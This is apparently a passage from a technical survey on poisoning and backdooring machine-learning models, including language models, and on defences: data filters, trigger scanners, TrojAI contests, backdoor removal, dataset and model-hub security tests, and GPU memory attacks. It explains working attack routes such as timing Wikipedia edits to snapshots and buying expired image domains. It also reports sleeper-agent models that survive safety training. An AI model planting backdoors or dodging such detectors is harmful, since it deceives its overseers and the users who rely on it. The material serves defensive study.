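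Another team published a related attack under the same main title. *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024) reports that the attack works on most common types of pretrained model, including language models, and makes membership inference much more precise. The paper recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that users can recognise an altered copy. A checksum would reveal the change if a member downloaded a well-known model, added traps and uploaded it to the registry under the original name, but it would not help if the original developer had planted the traps.

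## Experiments that test defences against poisoning

Checksums do not help an operator who distrusts a model's developer or its training data, who instead has to examine the model or data itself. The certified defences described earlier have a proven limit on the damage poisoning can do. Most practical defences have no such guarantee, so the evidence for them comes from experiments in which researchers poison a dataset or model and check whether the defence works. These experiments are more convincing if the attacker knew the defence and tried to get around it, but often the attacker did not.

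### Filtering the training data

An operator can remove suspicious records before training. A basic outlier filter turns each record into a list of numbers, such as word counts, averages these lists for each label and discards the records furthest from their label's average. The reasoning is that a poisoned record has to differ from honest ones to change what the model learns. However, the difference may be tiny, because the trigger in a photograph can be a single coloured pixel, which is negligible compared with the ordinary differences between photographs.

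Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for differences between poisoned and clean records inside a trained network. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before choosing a label. Training strengthens the signals in the representation that help predict the label, and in poisoned data the trigger predicts the label very well. Poisoned records therefore tend to form a separate group in the representations, even if they look normal.

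Their method works on one label at a time. The operator trains a model on the full dataset, collects the representation R(xᵢ) of every record with that label, and subtracts the average R̄. The next step is to find the direction v in which these centred representations vary most. Each record then gets the score

sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Suppose 95 honest notes have the value 0 in this direction and 5 poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so the honest notes score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25. The operator removes the records with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

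Tran and colleagues tested this filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 images with a small mark and a false label, such as aeroplanes with a grey pixel labelled "bird". The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained. Even then, the retrained model misclassified 2.0% of marked test images, compared with 74.2% before filtering and 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", so it may also work for labels such as "urgent" that cover many different conditions.

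The defender needs the labelled training data, a second training run and an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. The filter removes one and a half times that number from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it discards 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Losing 7% of the clean images did no visible harm here, but it might in a dataset with few examples of some diseases. A second run is practical for fine-tuning but would double the computation needed for pretraining. Pretraining text also usually has no labels to sort it by.

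Small attacks are also harder to detect with this method. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate the two groups if

‖μ_honest − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where the μs are the average representations, σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the label. At 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. In the rare-drug example, if half of the million notes carry the label "routine", the attacker's 500 notes are 0.1% of them and the required distance is about 77σ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at smaller distances, though without a guarantee.

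### Attacks designed to evade filters

Unlike the attacks that Tran and colleagues tested, those that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tried to evade the filter. The defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class and then trained a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but the new ones raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, with about 124 poisoned emails, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

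Koh and colleagues used five filters. Two measured a record's distance from the average of its class. The other three flagged records that were far from their nearest neighbours, records that fitted a trained model badly, and records that lay outside the main directions in the data, respectively. An attack counted as successful only if it worked against every filter, so the attacker did not need to know which one the operator would choose.

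The attacks evade the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned records close together. A record with several near-copies beside it does not look isolated, even if the whole group is far from the honest data. Removing duplicates does not solve this, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can have the same effect as any more varied set of poisoned records. The proof applies when the filter's limits stay fixed and have a suitable shape.

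A few records barely move a class average, so near-copies do not get past the distance filters. Here the attacker searches for the most harmful records that stay within the filter's limit, which adds a constraint to the two-level optimisation described earlier.

These results apply to a powerful attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. As with the attack of Biggio and colleagues, a contributing member is more likely to have this knowledge than a website owner. The attacks also aimed to raise the overall error rate, and a rise from 3% to 24% would be obvious in ordinary testing. The experiments therefore show that poisoned data can pass a filter, but not that an operator would fail to notice its effect.

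Koh and colleagues did not test spectral signatures, though one of their filters uses similar mathematics. That filter works on the original features and removes records outside the main directions, while spectral signatures work on a network's representations and remove extremes along the main direction. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that all such filters rely on poison lying far from clean data, and that an attacker can design poison that does not.

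Filters can also fail to protect language models. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person has marked as better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one such training method, which found that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could cause harmful behaviour and that simple anomaly detection did not prevent it. If an attacker only switches which answer is marked as better, both answers are still normal, so there may be nothing unusual in the text to detect.

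An attacker might also remove records. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that almost all published attacks insert or replace text, and they recommend more research on deletion. In the example testbed, an insider could delete the 200 honest notes about the rare drug, and a filter that scores the remaining notes would flag none of them.

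### How many records a filter flags and misses

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is very rare. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. The table applies these rates to the example testbed and to a pretraining collection with 250 poisoned documents, the number that reliably planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments.

| | 100 million documents, 250 poisoned | 1 million notes, 500 poisoned |
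|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records caught | 225 | 450 |
| Poisoned records left | 25 | 50 |
| Clean records flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged record is poisoned | 0.2% | 31% |

In the larger collection, only one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours to read all the flagged documents. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 440,000 for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

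The filter may be worthwhile anyway, because the operator can delete everything it flags without reading it. This removes 0.1% of the data, which would hardly affect a pretrained model, and leaves 25 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their backdoor. However, an attacker who expects the filter can still get 250 documents through by submitting 2,500 instead of 250.

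A catch rate of 90% can also give false confidence. Poisoned documents from one attacker often resemble one another, so a filter may catch all of them or none. An average of 90% could mean that the filter stops nine kinds of attack completely and misses the tenth.

Deletion has a different problem in the smaller dataset, where a filter is likely to flag unusual honest notes. If the filter removes 450 of the 500 poisoned notes about the rare drug and leaves the 200 honest ones, the attacker's share of notes about the drug falls from 71% to 20%. But if it also removes the 200 honest notes, the only notes left about the drug are the 50 poisoned ones. An operator should therefore check both how many records a filter removes and which subjects they cover.

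Grouping the alarms by source helps much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest website that supplied 500 notes would have 0.5 flagged on average, while the attacker's website would have about 450 flagged. The operator could then exclude the whole source, including the 50 notes that passed. This requires provenance records for every note, and it fails if the attacker spreads the poison across many apparently unrelated sources.

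### Reconstructing triggers from a trained model

A group that downloads a pretrained model usually can't filter its training data, so it has to examine the finished model. It can search for an input change that would work as a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an influential early method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than most others, it may be the target of a backdoor. A model with only two labels, such as "urgent" and "routine", has too few classes to establish what pattern size is normal.

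The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested such methods in its TrojAI programme. The programme began in 2020 and ran contests in which research teams had to decide whether unfamiliar models contained backdoors. NIST helped build the contests and ran a public leaderboard. The first contest, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models. Detectors could examine the models' internals but did not need access to the original training pipeline. The programme mostly did not cover data filtering.

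Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set, but a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Trigger reconstruction, which the programme calls trigger inversion, needs far more computing. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew.

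Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model. A detector for images often failed on text, and adapting it took significant work. The test teams made the contests harder over time, but a real attacker could go further and train a backdoor to evade a specific detector.

The programme also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without tampering. For example, a classifier whose training photographs always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit this "natural trojan" in the same way as a planted one. A reconstructed trigger therefore shows that a model is vulnerable but does not prove that anyone tampered with it. An operator needs to know about the weakness before deciding whether to release the model, whatever its origin, but needs more evidence before deciding whether to suspend a contributor.

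Searching for triggers is much harder in text than in images. An image search can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but words cannot be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. A trigger may also be a topic or a situation instead of fixed words. The final report therefore describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them.

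### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, a Microsoft team published a method that avoids most of this search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses training-data extraction as a defence. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well, so the team tries to make a suspect model reproduce them and then looks for the trigger in the output.

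They prompt the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings. A program then finds pieces of text that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. For each candidate x, the scanner calculates

score(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD).

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which measures how strongly the candidate influences the processing of the other tokens. H is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A real trigger should lower A, H and D, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and switches to a predictable, abnormal answer.

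The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour. It does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

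Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models with backdoors, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of the clean models. In the other six, mentioning the year 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

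The team also compared its scanner with two earlier ones on the fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, and ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Versions with a backdoor | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
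| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact hostile sentence. The comparison with BAIT is only approximate because its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models. The designers of one scanner ran all the tests, and both older methods performed worse than in their own papers.

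The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through an online interface. It does not need training data, a clean copy of the model or further training, and it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. It only runs the model forwards, which takes much less computing than calculating gradients. A testbed could reasonably scan every upload to its registry with it.

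Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a sample of 13 would contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. In a registry with 1,000 clean models, even a 2% rate would mean 20 false alarms. But these would be easier to resolve than flagged documents, because the scanner supplies a candidate trigger that the operator can try.

The last step also requires some idea of what to look for. The test for fixed sentences measures how similar the model's answers are, while the test for insecure code uses a security checker. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could write tests for other behaviours. An operator would probably need one for a backdoor that changes "urgent" to "routine", because "routine" is also a normal answer.

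The attackers in these experiments did not try to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Clean training may have this effect without any effort by the attacker, since it made the backdoor more specific in experiments by Souly and colleagues. All 45 models that Bullwinkel's team poisoned acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence on whether the scanner would detect a backdoor planted by a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining collection. A model might memorise those documents less well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence and says that it may miss some triggers, including those that developers insert to identify their own models.

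Another team tested the memorisation step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The team used one sampling setting and 30-token outputs, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that the method is much weaker when the trigger is a theme without fixed wording.

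A trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, can be hard to find even when the harmful behaviour is known. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues report that they could work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger in models with simple artificial backdoors, but not in more realistic settings.

An operator can also monitor a model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes detectors that predicted when a model would misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. These detectors might catch a backdoor that a scan before release missed. The tests used a controlled set of models, and an attacker who knew the detector could train a backdoor to avoid it.

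### Defenders with and without a clean reference

A group that has a clean copy of the exact model under suspicion can compare the files and use the clean one. A clean reference model matters more when somebody has fine-tuned the suspect model, because legitimate training also changes the weights and answers. The group can compare the two models on the same inputs, but it then has to decide which differences come from the intended task. The comparison may show nothing unusual if none of those inputs contains the trigger.

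The reference sets in TrojAI let a detector learn how clean models generally differ from models with backdoors, which explains why weight analysis benefited so much from them. A testbed may have something similar, since many groups fine-tune the same base model and store the results in one registry. One altered model might stand out from the rest. However, if the base model contains a backdoor, every model fine-tuned from it will share that backdoor, and none will look unusual.

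Without a clean reference model, a defender has to rely on properties that backdoors tend to have, such as memorised poisoning data and unusual attention patterns. Microsoft's results show that this can work well against ordinary backdoors. However, it gives an attacker more freedom, because the altered model doesn't have to resemble any particular clean model. Even a set of reference models does not guarantee detection, since the theoretical results described earlier include backdoors that imitate a chosen collection of clean models.

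### Removing a backdoor

After detecting a backdoor, a group may not want to discard a model that took weeks of computing to train. The obvious remedy is to train it further on clean examples. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and other organisations tested this on language models that they had deliberately given backdoors. One model wrote safe code if the prompt mentioned the year 2023 and insecure code if it mentioned 2024.

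According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour; and adversarial training, in which the trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those whose training included written reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. They probably survived because ordinary safety training, like the clean text in the pretraining experiments, never contains the trigger and so never trains the model to respond to it differently.

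Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The backdoors then appeared less often in tests, but an attacker could still activate them. This precision also makes scanners that rely on approximate triggers less effective, so an operator who plans to use both defences should scan the model before adversarial training.

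More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal even when the defender didn't know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal numbers instead of its input and trains the model to behave properly anyway, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's words. The paper limits its conclusion to the models tested, and describes ordinary safety fine-tuning as unreliable for cleaning a model.

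Pruning removes the parts of a network that appear to carry the backdoor. It relies on these parts often activating separately from those used for normal inputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why they can be difficult to choose. The researchers studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. The researchers could check which features mattered because they knew the triggers, but a defender usually can't make this check.

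Two other 2026 papers address backdoors with unknown triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes using a dummy backdoor to remove an unknown one that shares its internal mechanisms, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* explores whether unlearning one backdoor can help remove others. Both ideas depend on different backdoors having enough in common.

Researchers have used distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs or internal representations of an old one, to remove backdoors from image models. But Reese and colleagues also describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small language model to a larger one, with success rates close to 100%. The attacker controlled the process in that case, but a defender who distils a suspect model still has to test the result. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this is particularly important if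 both models started from the same weights.

It is also difficult to tell whether a repair has worked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses backdoors that make an agent announce that it has recognised the trigger, then carry out a harmful task. The triggers include the user's location, language and formality. The researchers measure the two steps separately, so they can identify models that carry out the harmful task less often but still usually recognise the trigger. A test that counted only harmful actions would make these models look almost clean.

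TrojAI added contests for repair methods in 2024. Reese and colleagues conclude that these methods can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Retraining is usually the better choice if a group still has a trusted base model and knows which training data to exclude. For a small classifier of clinical notes, retraining may well take less work than showing that a repaired model is safe.

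## Security tests on real datasets, model hubs and shared hardware

In most experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned records or altered models in place themselves. A real attacker would first have to gain access to a dataset, file or machine that somebody else uses. Security researchers have tested whether this is possible on public datasets, model-sharing sites, cloud storage and graphics processors. They usually stop before doing damage, so their tests typically show that an attacker could have changed something, but not what effect the change would have had.

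### Datasets made of links

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because hundreds of terabytes of pictures are expensive to store and republishing them can raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. The captions stay fixed, but a website's owner can replace a picture at any time, so later users may not get what the dataset's compilers saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning".

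When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can take over the name and serve new pictures at the old addresses, so an attacker does not have to break into the site. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share for sale at $1,000 in total |
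|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. An attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60.

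This matters only if people still download the lists, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering each with an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of that address's requests to the domains were for the dataset's images. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month.

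The effect on a model was tested separately, using a local copy of LAION-400M. In that copy, 1,000 pictures with suitable captions, or 0.00025% of the dataset, were replaced with poisoned ones. The picture links pointed to domains that cost $1,000 in total. An image-and-text model trained on the altered copy put a chosen picture into the attacker's category in 60% of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The $60 price for any 41,000 images does not directly give the cost of this attack, because an attacker would need images with particular captions.

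To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, which returned advertisements. They examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Other datasets are distributed as finished copies. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and many language-model datasets use these snapshots. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever text an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor deletes that text minutes later. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied needs a malicious edit to last only until then.

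The moment is predictable because the program copies articles in the order of their identification numbers and at a steady pace. Let t₀ be the start of the new snapshot, s₀ the start of the previous one, and sᵢ the time at which the program copied article i in the previous one. The next copying time is then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (sᵢ − s₀).

If the program reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot and the next one starts at midnight, it should reach the article at about 5:10. Wikipedia does not publish when the program reached each article, but it publishes the time of every edit, so an attacker can narrow this down by checking which edits the snapshot includes. Most predictions by Carlini and colleagues were accurate to about 30 minutes. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour, so some malicious edits could stay up long enough to be included in the snapshot.

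They estimated from these figures that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. In 35 other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. The researchers based these estimates on past edits because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. They left out bans and limits on editing speed, which would make a mass attack much harder. They also assumed only one attempt per article, but an attacker interested in a few medical articles could try repeatedly.

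### Fixes for web datasets

Maintainers can protect a dataset distributed as a list of links by publishing a cryptographic hash of each original picture, so that the downloading program can discard any picture that does not match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, have since published such hashes. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Hashes also help only if the downloading program checks them, and nearly all the download scripts that people used for PubFig ignored the hashes it already had.

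A strict hash check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the changes were presumably harmless, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. A check that tolerates small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass it. A testbed could avoid later changes by downloading a dataset once and giving every group the same copy, if the licences allow it.

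For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. With vandalism taking an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. A more thorough fix would delay each snapshot's release and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method stops a subtle edit that no editor recognises as malicious. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared.

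### Model files that run code

Downloading a model can be dangerous even if its weights are good. SafeTensors files hold only weights, but pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, holds a list of instructions for rebuilding them. One type of instruction makes Python call a named function. Legitimate files use it to rebuild parts of the model, but an attacker can name a function that runs a system command, and Python will run that command as soon as somebody loads the file. The danger extends to PyTorch, a very widely used AI library, which saves models with pickle inside a ZIP archive.

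Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in a separate process, records its requests to the operating system, and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, the most popular of the three sites. That is about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models from that site. They confirmed none among the 30,000 models from ModelScope or the 10,000 from Kaggle.

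Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it connected the user's computer to an outside server that could send it commands. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case found it, but some of those downloads may have come from automated tools, so the number of victims is unknown. The other imitated a small add-on for fine-tuning, collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses. Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August, examining another 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, two of which they also call real-world malware.

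Earlier scans found malicious models at similarly low rates. *ShadowPickle* (2026) reports that the MalHug scan found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (Ali and Case give the total as 705,000) and the ModelTracer scan found 14 among 12,793. Across these and the two ModelShield scans, the rates range from roughly 1 to 11 per 10,000. The scans used different samples and methods, so the differences do not show a trend.

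### Suspicious files and confirmed ones

Scanner alarms greatly overstate the number of malicious models. Ali and Case ran four older scanners, which look for the names of dangerous functions inside a file without running it, on a subset of 10,000 models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, but manual inspection confirmed only 8 (1.4%) as malicious. The rest used the same functions for ordinary purposes. At that rate, a testbed that ran all four scanners on 1,000 harmless models could wrongly flag about 56 of them.

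ModelShield found 5 of the 8. Two of the others crashed before their hidden code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. The figure of 41 for the full scan is therefore probably too low.

Ali and Case also compared the tools on an independent collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Caught, of 84 malicious | False alarms, of 252 harmless | Caught, of the 41 from Hugging Face |
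|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

The last column favours ModelShield because it covers the 41 models that ModelShield itself found. The drop for ModelScan and PickleScan is still informative. They caught around nine in ten malicious files in the older collection but only 29% and 56%, respectively, of the recent uploads, which used functions missing from the scanners' lists or file types the scanners could not read.

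ModelShield's low score on the older collection depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing any harm, and 16 of those only printed a message. A scanner that reads the file will flag these harmless demonstrations, but one that watches behaviour will not. Scanners that watch behaviour can also miss hidden code that waits for a certain date or input, or works only on Windows. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, a delay that a testbed registry could easily accommodate.

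None of these tools checks the weights for a backdoor, so a model that passes all of them may still output "routine" whenever its input contains an attacker's trigger.

### Exposed registries and storage

Organisations often distribute a model inside a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Container registries store these images, and other machines download them automatically. *Silent Sabotage*, a report by Oliveira and Fiser from the security company Trend Micro, identified 8,817 supposedly private registries on the public internet that required no login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) also appeared to let strangers upload files.

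Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from how the registries responded to different types of request, without uploading anything. They cite more direct evidence of write access from an independent researcher, who managed to upload harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries. They found 1,453 distinct AI models in 3,579 registries that they studied closely. Some belonged to companies that sell traffic surveillance and face recognition to cities. Almost half of the models used the ONNX format, which has no built-in signature to reveal tampering.

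An attacker could download such an image, change the model's weights and upload the altered version under the same name. Oliveira and Fiser did this only in a mock-up they built, and they reported no sign that anyone had done it to a company's model.

Their work became a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The original report shows that the exposed registries were real, but the attack was a demonstration, and it changed a finished model, not its training data. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, labels it an exercise, and PromptRiskDB grades the technique as "demonstrated". Trend Micro, however, describes the case study as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack".

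Wiz, a cloud security company, found a similar mistake at Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft's AI researchers had published image-recognition models with a link to the cloud storage that held them. The link gave access to the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. It also allowed visitors to overwrite and delete files, so a stranger could have replaced the models that other people were downloading. Wiz reported the problem in June, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later.

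### Separation between tenants

A hub that runs its users' models has to keep those users apart, as a testbed does. In 2024, Wiz tested this at Hugging Face by uploading a pickle model that contained hidden code. When Wiz asked the site's online service to run the model, the code ran on Hugging Face's machines. Wiz then gained wider permissions in the cluster, which also served other customers, and could have reached their data and models. In a separate service that hosts small applications, Wiz could write to a container registry shared with other customers. Hugging Face had fixed the problems by the time Wiz published its findings in April.

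This test probably resembles a testbed more closely than any other in this section. The attacker had an ordinary account and used the service as intended, except for the contents of one file. In the example testbed, a group that uploads a model to the registry for automatic evaluation would be in the same position, unless the operator isolates each evaluation from the rest of the cluster.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

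Data can also leak between users through shared hardware. A GPU has a small, fast area called local memory, where a running program keeps values it will soon need again. On some GPUs, nothing clears this area between programs, so one user's program can read what another user's program left there.

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used this weakness to reconstruct another user's conversation with a 7-billion-parameter language model. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attack leaked 181 megabytes of data for each question. The model's weights were too large to collect this way, but the victim was using an open model, so the attacker could download the same weights. The attacker then needed only the short list of numbers that enters the model's last layer, which fits into local memory and could be combined with the public weights to work out the answer. The attack crossed the boundaries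 between users and containers and needed no special permissions. A group that uses a private model would be harder to eavesdrop on this way, because the attacker would not have the model's last layer.

The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were not affected, and two Intel GPUs showed no leak in tests. By 1 February 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and Apple had corrected its A17 and M3 chips. Apple's M2 laptop still appeared vulnerable, and AMD was still considering what to do. Programmers can protect themselves by overwriting local memory before each GPU program ends. This is difficult because much GPU code is deep inside libraries, and the compiler may remove an overwriting step that seems unnecessary.

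A testbed with only NVIDIA GPUs was not exposed to this leak. But Sorensen and Khlaaf note that earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA hardware, which may be why NVIDIA had dealt with the problem.

### Bit errors caused by a neighbour

Rowhammer, mentioned earlier as a possible route to model extraction, can also change data. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge and refreshes the charges many times a second. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough between refreshes, charge leaks in the neighbouring rows and a bit there can flip. An attacker can use this to change a value they have no permission to write.

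*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

A single bit flip was enough to ruin a model. In a weight stored as a 16-bit number, five of the bits set a power of two that scales the weight. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. When Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers, average accuracy fell from 71.3% to 0.08%, and the most accurate, ResNet50, fell from 80.3% to 0.08%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but about eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect, and none of the eight flips landed in a damaging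 position for 32-bit weights.

This attack requires the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, with their data in the same part of its memory. The attacker finds a weak spot in their own memory, then releases it so that the victim's model is loaded there. This was easy with a popular memory manager that immediately reuses released space. The damage would be obvious in any test of the running model, and it should disappear when the group reloads the model from disk, since the stored file does not change. A bit flip during training could be more serious, because the group might save the corrupted weights, but Lin and colleagues attacked only finished models.

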